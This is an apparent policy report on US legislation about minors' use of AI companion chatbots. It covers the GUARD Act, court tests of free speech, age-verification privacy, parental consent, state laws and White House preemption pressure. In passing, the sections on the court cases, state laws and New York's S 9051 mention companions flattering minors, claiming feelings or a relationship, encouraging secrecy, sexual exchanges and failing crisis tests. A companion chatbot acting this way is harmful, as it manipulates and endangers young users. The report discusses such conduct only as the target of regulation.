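American courts usually test laws that restrict speech in one of two ways. Under strict scrutiny, which most laws fail, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content, and intermediate scrutiny to laws that affect speech only incidentally.

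EPPC hopes courts will apply the easier test. It advises states to argue that the bill regulates features, which EPPC considers harmful to children whatever the chatbot talks about. It also relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the ruling on pornography sites, in which the Supreme Court said that adults "have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification". EPPC says only that the ruling could persuade courts to treat companion laws the same way.

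*Paxton* may not support the ban on companions. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that the Texas law restricted minors' access to material that is obscene for them. The First Amendment does not protect that access, so any burden on adults was "only incidental", as quoted by SCOTUSblog. *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that the ruling is narrow and notes that the law applied to sites with more than a third of their content in that category. EFF agrees that the reasoning covers only certain sexual material. A teenager's conversation with a companion about loneliness or a fantasy novel is not obscene. If chatbot output is speech, which the judge in the Garcia case left open, most of it is probably protected even for minors. The GUARD Act's rule on sexual content therefore seems more likely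 to survive in court than its ban on companions.

The argument about features is more promising for EPPC, but the bill's definition weakens it. A court would have to look at what a chatbot said to decide whether it gave advice beyond a factual answer or discussed personal matters. R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* argues that the federal bill is not neutral about content and is far from the least restrictive way to protect minors. Huddleston and Londoño's *GUARD Act Puts Policymakers, Not Parents, in Charge of Kids' AI Use* (Cato, 2026) adds that the Supreme Court struck down limits on violent video games and the early internet, and that nobody has sufficiently proved the harm from AI. If a court applied strict scrutiny, the shortage of studies on minors would become a serious legal problem for the campaign.

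No court appears to have ruled on an age limit for chatbots yet. Rulings on similar laws have been mixed. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked a Texas law requiring age checks in app stores, comparing it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. Texas appealed. In February 2026 a judge blocked Virginia's social media law because its age check burdened adults' and minors' access to protected speech, Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2026). In June a Nebraska judge blocked age verification and parental consent rules but let stand a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

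States have won some of these cases too. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to rule California's age-estimation rule unconstitutional on its face on the evidence before it. In June the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over its social media law for minors. Masnick and Gellis, who are critics of such laws, follow these cases on the technology blog Techdirt. The blog's account of the Ohio ruling describes age verification spreading beyond pornography after *Paxton*.

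The ruling most helpful to EPPC's argument about features came in August, when a judge considered personalised feeds for minors a "mirror" of users' own interests, not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). But a chatbot composes new sentences, which look more like speech than a feed's arrangement of other people's posts.

### Privacy

To keep minors out, a platform has to check everyone, so adults would also have to prove who they are. Huddleston and Londoño illustrate the risk with an October 2025 breach at 5CA, a company handling age verification for the chat platform Discord. The breach exposed the IDs of 70,000 users.

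EPPC responds by pointing to the deletion rule. Its summary says companies must delete all identifying information after granting access, but omits the bill's exception for continuing compliance. Courts might read that exception strictly, letting a company keep only a note that the user had passed, or leniently, letting it keep the document itself. The reasonable-efforts defence gives companies a motive to keep more, since they may need to show that they checked. Users could sue a company that knowingly kept too much, which gives the rule some force, but deletion doesn't protect data stolen during the check.

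The amended GUARD Act would forbid companies to sell or share age-verification data. It would also let an app store or device maker confirm a user's age, so fewer companies would need to see the user's identity document. EFF objects that these methods still depend on a person's real identity, and that millions of Americans lack a current government ID or an account at a major bank. The bill would also make companies recheck users periodically, and EFF pointed out in an earlier critique that they must then either keep the data or collect it again.

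Littlejohn and Hiner say age checks are now "cheap, easy, secure, and effective". The Discord breach is evidence that the checks are not secure, and ITIF says young people easily get around many of them.

Feature restrictions can raise the same problem if they apply only to minors. Chamber of Progress told Maryland senators in *Oppose HB 952* (2026) that a bill with no explicit age check would still push companies towards one, because they would need to know which users were minors. NetChoice complained in *Testimony in Opposition to PA HB 2006* (2026) that a Pennsylvania bill would force companies to collect sensitive data from all users just to identify the minors. Both associations have an interest in stopping regulation, but they are right that a company cannot treat minors differently without some idea of which users are minors.

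### Parental authority

The GUARD Act does not let parents consent to their children's use of AI companions. The think tank ITIF argues in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* that a blanket ban ignores the differences between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old, or between two 16-year-olds. Huddleston and Londoño think chatbots could help some children with disabilities such as autism. EFF imagines a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child.

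EPPC replies that parents now have to find and block every way a child could reach a companion, which it calls "a near impossible task". It wants to put that burden on the companies. This is a good argument for keeping children out by default, but it does not explain why a parent who has looked at a product and approves of it should have no say. A law could bar minors by default and still let parents give permission. Supporters could answer that many parents would agree without reading anything, and that companies would design the consent screen to encourage this. That fear is reasonable, but neither the bill's text nor EPPC's summary makes this argument.

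### Breadth and lost benefits

The amendment addressed some of the broadest criticism. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* criticises 30-minute notices and identity checks for every chatbot user, neither of which is in the amended bill. The day before the committee acted, Huddleston and Londoño warned that the bill would keep minors from tutors, language practice and even chatbots that help customise a burrito. The burrito example was already doubtful, since the original bill exempted chatbots that could not go beyond a narrow purpose.

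EFF accepts that the new definition is narrower but finds it unclear in borderline cases. For instance, a customer-service chatbot that responds kindly to a frustrated customer might count as a companion. Because fines can reach $250,000, EFF expects small developers to block young users rather than take the risk. The Reason Foundation proposes a safe harbour for companies that take reasonable safety measures. EPPC's bill includes a similar protection, a reasonable-efforts defence, but the GUARD Act does not.

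The trade associations make similar complaints about state feature restrictions. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 316* (2026) claims that the Illinois definition would cover office software that learns a worker's preferences. Chamber of Progress worries about the effect on AI tutors in Maryland and cites a review of 62 studies in which chatbots generally improved learning. These objections are weaker against EPPC's model, because office software rarely has a persona or asks about a user's private life. A friendly tutor that remembered a pupil and asked about problems at home would be a harder case.

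Evidence that chatbots help pupils learn doesn't show that companions do. ITIF says companions can serve minors as therapists and coaches, but admits that researchers have not studied their effects enough. Companions did much worse than general-purpose chatbots in the crisis tests, which is good reason to doubt that today's companions are ready to act as therapists.

### Rival designs

Some groups that share the campaigners' alarm would prefer a different law. Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, welcomed the bill in its *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025) but argued that the most effective approach is to forbid features that maximise engagement at the expense of young people's safety. It also wanted age verification to focus on keeping dangerous features away from minors. Hiner's Young People's Alliance signed the statement, though Hiner praised the GUARD Act without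 these reservations in the article for IFS.

Fairplay then worked with the Consumer Federation of America and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) on a model bill of their own. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* covers all chatbots and protects users of every age. It limits the use of personal data, which companies need to make a chatbot act like a companion who knows the user. It also restricts the use of chat logs for advertising and bars chatbots from claiming they can give qualified medical or legal advice. Because the same rules protect everyone, companies would have less reason to find out who is a minor. In July 2026 two House Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, introduced a federal People-First Chatbot Act.

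Cruz and Schatz's bill, the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act*, would give parents more control. A child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account, with time and memory limits and monitoring tools. Teenagers could have their own accounts, fixed at the most protective settings, but every minor would need verifiable parental consent to open an account. The bill would therefore let parents make the choice that EPPC and Hawley would deny them, but it would also leave them with the burden that EPPC wants to lift. ITIF likes the emphasis on parents but warns that monitoring could expose teenagers who ask a chatbot about something they do not feel safe discussing at home.

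ITIF would rather have parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for that marking and block the child, without asking anyone for an identity document. But the system is optional, so it would not protect children whose parents never switched it on.

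## Which states acted, and did any adopt the ban?

No state appears to have enacted the general ban on AI companions for minors that EPPC proposed. More than a dozen states have passed chatbot laws since 2025, nearly all of which restrict features or impose safety duties. New York came closest to a ban in 2026, with a rule that bars companions for minors on social media platforms.

### The first laws, in 2025

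California's SB 243 requires a companion chatbot to disclose that it is not a person, at the start and again during long conversations. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and must protect minors from sexual exchanges. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's S 3008C also requires disclosure and a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and it applies to users of all ages.

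Two other states passed narrower rules that year, according to Jared Hayden's April 2026 report for the Institute for Family Studies. Texas prohibited AI that encourages self-harm, violence or crime. New Hampshire made chatbot owners criminally and civilly liable if a chatbot urges a child towards sex, drugs, self-harm or violence. Neither California's law nor New Hampshire's makes companies verify ages.

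California's legislature also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have let companies offer companion chatbots to minors only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. A company that could not meet this condition would have had to shut minors out. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, warning that such broad restrictions might lead to a total ban on minors' use.

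### The laws of 2026

Public Citizen counted 11 new laws in ten states by June 23, 2026. California and New York each added another in the autumn. Public Citizen sorts the laws by how much they protect minors. Its "extreme harms" group includes SB 243, and its "manipulative features" group includes stricter bills such as AB 1064.

| State | Law | Legislature | Main effect for minors | Bars minors from companions? |
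|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Law signed in September | Democratic | Developers must assess and reduce risks to children and undergo an independent audit | No |
| Colorado | HB 1263 | Democratic | Protection from extreme harms | No |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Democratic | Protection from extreme harms | No |
| Georgia | SB 540 | Republican | Limits on some manipulative features | No |
| Idaho | S 1297 | Republican | Protection from extreme harms | No |
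| Iowa | SF 2417 | Republican | Protection from extreme harms | No |
| Nebraska | LB 525 | Republican majority, officially nonpartisan | Protection from extreme harms | No |
| New York | A10008C | Democratic | No companions on social media platforms | Only on those platforms |
| New York | S 9051 | Democratic | A dozen "unsafe" companion features forbidden | No |
| Oregon | SB 1546 | Democratic | Protection from extreme harms | No |
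| Tennessee | SB 1700 | Republican | Protection from extreme harms | No |
| Tennessee | SB 1493 | Republican | Unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative | No |
| Washington | HB 2225 | Democratic | Limits on manipulative features | No |

The laws have much in common. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, found in *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) that most companion bills require a notice that the user is talking to an AI. New York and Washington require the notice to be repeated every three hours in long conversations. Rules for minors often forbid sexual content and simulated romance, and many bills require chatbots to refer users who mention self-harm to sources of help.

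### What New York banned

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S 9051 on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1. The "ban" described in news coverage restricts what a companion may do with a user under 18. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), a companion may not suggest to a minor that it is a real person or that it has emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with them. It also may not use flattery, send sexually explicit messages, or encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour. The state attorney general can sue, and the penalties can include damages, destruction of data and closure of the chatbot.

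A 15-year-old in New York could therefore still talk to a girlfriend character about a breakup, but the character couldn't say that it loved him or ask him to keep their conversations secret. A company whose product depends on that kind of talk might prefer to turn minors away, so for that company S 9051 could work much like EPPC's ban. Makers of general-purpose chatbots would find it easier to comply, though perhaps not with the rule on flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined. It may be hard to say, for example, when praise for a pupil's essay becomes flattery.

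Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called S 9051 "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". His group supplies much of the research that EPPC uses to argue for a ban, so people can evidently see the same evidence and support a feature restriction rather than a ban.

New York's other law, A10008C, is a limited access ban. Public Citizen describes it as a ban on companions for minors on social media platforms, which would cover a character built into Instagram but not necessarily a separate companion app. By late June, both chambers in New York and the Senate in California had also passed moratoriums on companion chatbots in toys. Bans on companions in particular products seem to win support more easily than a ban that would keep even 17-year-olds from using them anywhere.

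### The bills that failed

Public Citizen's tracker describes only one of its nearly 90 entries, Minnesota's HF 1991, as preventing minors from accessing chatbots. The bill failed in 2026. Minnesota numbers its bills in order over a two-year session, so the bill's low number means it was introduced in early 2025, months before EPPC published its model.

Many of the failures were in states where social conservatives might have expected to succeed. In Alabama, Florida, Kansas, Louisiana, Missouri, Oklahoma, South Carolina, South Dakota and Utah, every chatbot bill on the list failed or was withdrawn by its sponsor. Arizona's Republican legislature passed HB 2311, but the Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed it. Public Citizen puts that bill in its "extreme harms" group, so the veto blocked safeguards rather than a ban.

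Most state bills fail, so these defeats do not prove that legislators opposed the idea. Public Citizen followed roughly 85 chatbot bills in 2026, and 11 of them, about 13%, had become law by June. The IFS report gives a similar rate, 12%, for all AI bills that states considered in 2025.

Twelve of the failed bills would have restricted manipulative features but let parents lift the restrictions. Ten of the twelve were in Republican-controlled legislatures, and none had passed by June. The Republican sponsors evidently wanted parents to make the final decision, which EPPC's model would not allow.

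### Did the campaign influence any state law?

Nobody has shown that EPPC or IFS influenced a particular state chatbot law. Public Citizen's list does not record who drafted or supported each bill. Evidence of influence would be wording copied from the SAFE CHAT Act, or a sponsor who credited the think tanks. The laws in the table show little sign of it, since none contains that act's main provision, a general duty to refuse minors. The campaigners may still have helped by drawing attention to the issue, but parents also drew attention to it by testifying and filing lawsuits.

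Legislators also had other drafts to choose from. Public Citizen and EPIC each offered a model bill, and McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products. Any of these groups could have influenced a feature restriction in a Republican state.

### The executive order and the White House

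Most of the campaigners supported the president, which made the White House a more awkward opponent for them than the technology companies. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The president cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of EPIC argued in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), so the order relied on the threat of lawsuits and lost funding.

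The White House promised to spare state laws that protect children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). MultiState thinks this cleared the way for chatbot laws in states run by either party. As of June, the Associated Press had seen no sign that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under the order. Broadband Breakfast does mention a Justice Department suit over Colorado's AI Act, but that law mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems, and Colorado replaced it in May before any court ruled.

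The White House put more pressure on bills that went beyond chatbots. Utah's HB 286, the IFS-supported bill on advanced AI systems, died after the White House sent a letter against it in February 2026. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the White House for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". A separate Utah bill on chatbots, HB 438, also failed.

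Something similar happened in Nebraska and Tennessee, where Republican senators had introduced transparency bills modelled on laws in California and New York. Both sponsors narrowed their bills to chatbots after hearing from the White House, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Ken Yager, the Tennessee sponsor, said openly that the White House had called that morning and suggested the amendment. Neither narrowed bill passed, but both states enacted other chatbot laws the same year. This fits the promise to spare child-safety laws, since officials objected to rules for AI developers in general and were readier to accept rules for chatbots.

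Florida is harder to reconcile with the promise. Governor Ron DeSantis backed SB 482, a broad "AI Bill of Rights" that included limits on chatbots for minors. The state Senate passed it, but the White House contacted the House speaker, Daniel Perez, who then refused to take it up. Perez said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. The administration therefore helped stop one of the bills that would have let parents lift the restrictions, though it may have objected to parts of the bill that did not concern minors' use of chatbots.

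In Missouri, the risk of losing funding mattered more than any letter. Senator Joe Nicola had a bill to ban harmful deepfakes, deny AI legal personhood and make owners or operators responsible for harm their systems cause. Two fellow Republicans held it up because they feared losing almost $90 million in broadband funds, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Nicola replied that Texas had passed AI laws and kept its funding. When he called the White House to argue for the bill, an official there described it as too broad and some of its penalties as "a bit steep". By April he was on the eleventh draft.

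### The Republican legislators' letter and Sacks's answer

In March 2026 more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump to complain about the pressure on Utah and other states. They called state action "fully consistent with conservative principles". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology policy advocacy group, helped to coordinate the letter, according to IFS's *The White House’s AI Strongarming Frustrates Fellow Republicans* (2026). The legislators' anger may still have been sincere. But the letter defended state AI laws in general, including rules for leading AI laboratories, so it is not evidence that the signatories wanted to bar minors from companion chatbots.

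Later that month, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, answered for the administration that "parental empowerment" should guide policy on children and technology. He dismissed as "nonsensical" the complaint, which EPPC also makes, that this puts too much burden on parents. IFS's *The White House and Republican Lawmakers Are Still at Odds on AI* (2026) quotes him asking, "Do you want the government to decide what kids should see?"

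Sacks also wanted a single national rule and complained of fifty states "going in fifty different directions". That argument is separate from the question of parental control. Congress could pass a national rule that bars minors from companion chatbots, as Hawley wants, or leave states to write fifty different rules that all let parents decide.

### Does the IFS count answer the patchwork complaint?

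IFS replied to Sacks in April with Hayden's report. Sacks had cited 1,200 AI bills that states introduced in 2026. Hayden looked instead at the laws states passed between 2023 and 2025 and found 276 that dealt with AI in some way. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, put specific rules on companies that develop or deploy AI.

Hayden's count is a good answer to the figure of 1,200, because a company doesn't have to obey a bill that fails. The 12% figure means much less, because the 276 laws include state budgets with money for AI research, rules for government agencies and bans on deepfakes. A company with a national product has to follow the 33 laws however many budgets the states pass. The number 33 also depends on what counts as regulating a company, since Hayden separately lists 69 consumer-protection laws in 28 states.

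A patchwork of state laws is a problem if the rules differ, and counting the laws doesn't show whether they do. Hayden argues that the laws express common concerns, such as safety and transparency, but concedes that their definitions and language vary. Both points seem right for chatbots. Most states want disclosure and a response to suicidal users, and a company could probably meet those demands with one design, but from January it will also have to determine what counts as flattery under New York's rules.

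Hayden's report is out of date on chatbots. It found ten chatbot laws from the three years to the end of 2025, and states passed 11 more in the first half of 2026. By August ITIF was warning that nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety could soon produce a patchwork of laws that made compliance harder without protecting children. Hayden does not oppose all preemption and favours the approach in a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which would let states pass stronger protections for children than the federal ones.

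### The GUARD Act in Congress

The campaign's biggest success in Congress came on April 30, 2026, when the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Hawley called the bill's approach "very modest". A month earlier, a Los Angeles court had found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* reported that Hawley then said Congress should ban AI chatbots for minors, which would go well beyond the bill.

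Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version on the day of the vote. According to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, Foushee wanted to keep the bill from stalling in the House, as earlier children's bills had after the Senate approved them.

The committee sent the amended GUARD Act to the full Senate on May 11, and the bill went onto the Senate's calendar, which made it eligible for a vote but did not schedule one. The U.S. Senate record shows no later action, and neither chamber had passed the bill by early December. Unless both do so before this Congress ends in early January, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The unanimous committee vote is good evidence of support in both parties, but Senate leaders did not hold a floor vote in the seven months the bill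 was eligible for one.

Other children's bills have moved further. On June 29 the House passed an online safety package by a large majority, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called the package "toothless". Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots in August. The two chambers therefore still had to agree on a text.

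Hawley has pursued other ways to hold companies liable. He and Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, wrote a bill that would make it easier for victims of child sexual abuse to sue online platforms. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported in November that senators had put that bill in a package of changes to the annual defence bill. On November 16, Hawley and Durbin introduced another bill to stop companies from forcing cases about harm to minors online into private arbitration. EPPC's model bill would do the same for cases about companion chatbots.

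### Preemption in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI rules. In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed suspending state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Key members of both parties attacked it. By then, the White House was offering Congress the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a law on digital replicas of people in exchange for preemption (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). Some campaigners might find this tempting because it would give them age checks across the country, though it could block action by the state legislatures, where they have won most often. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block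 unsafe models*).

The leading House bill is now the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave state protections for minors in place, so New York's list of unsafe features would probably survive. It is less clear whether California's September law would, because it protects children by requiring an outside audit. On November 19 Trahan, whose party takes control of the House in January, proposed also preserving any state law that protects people better than the federal one.
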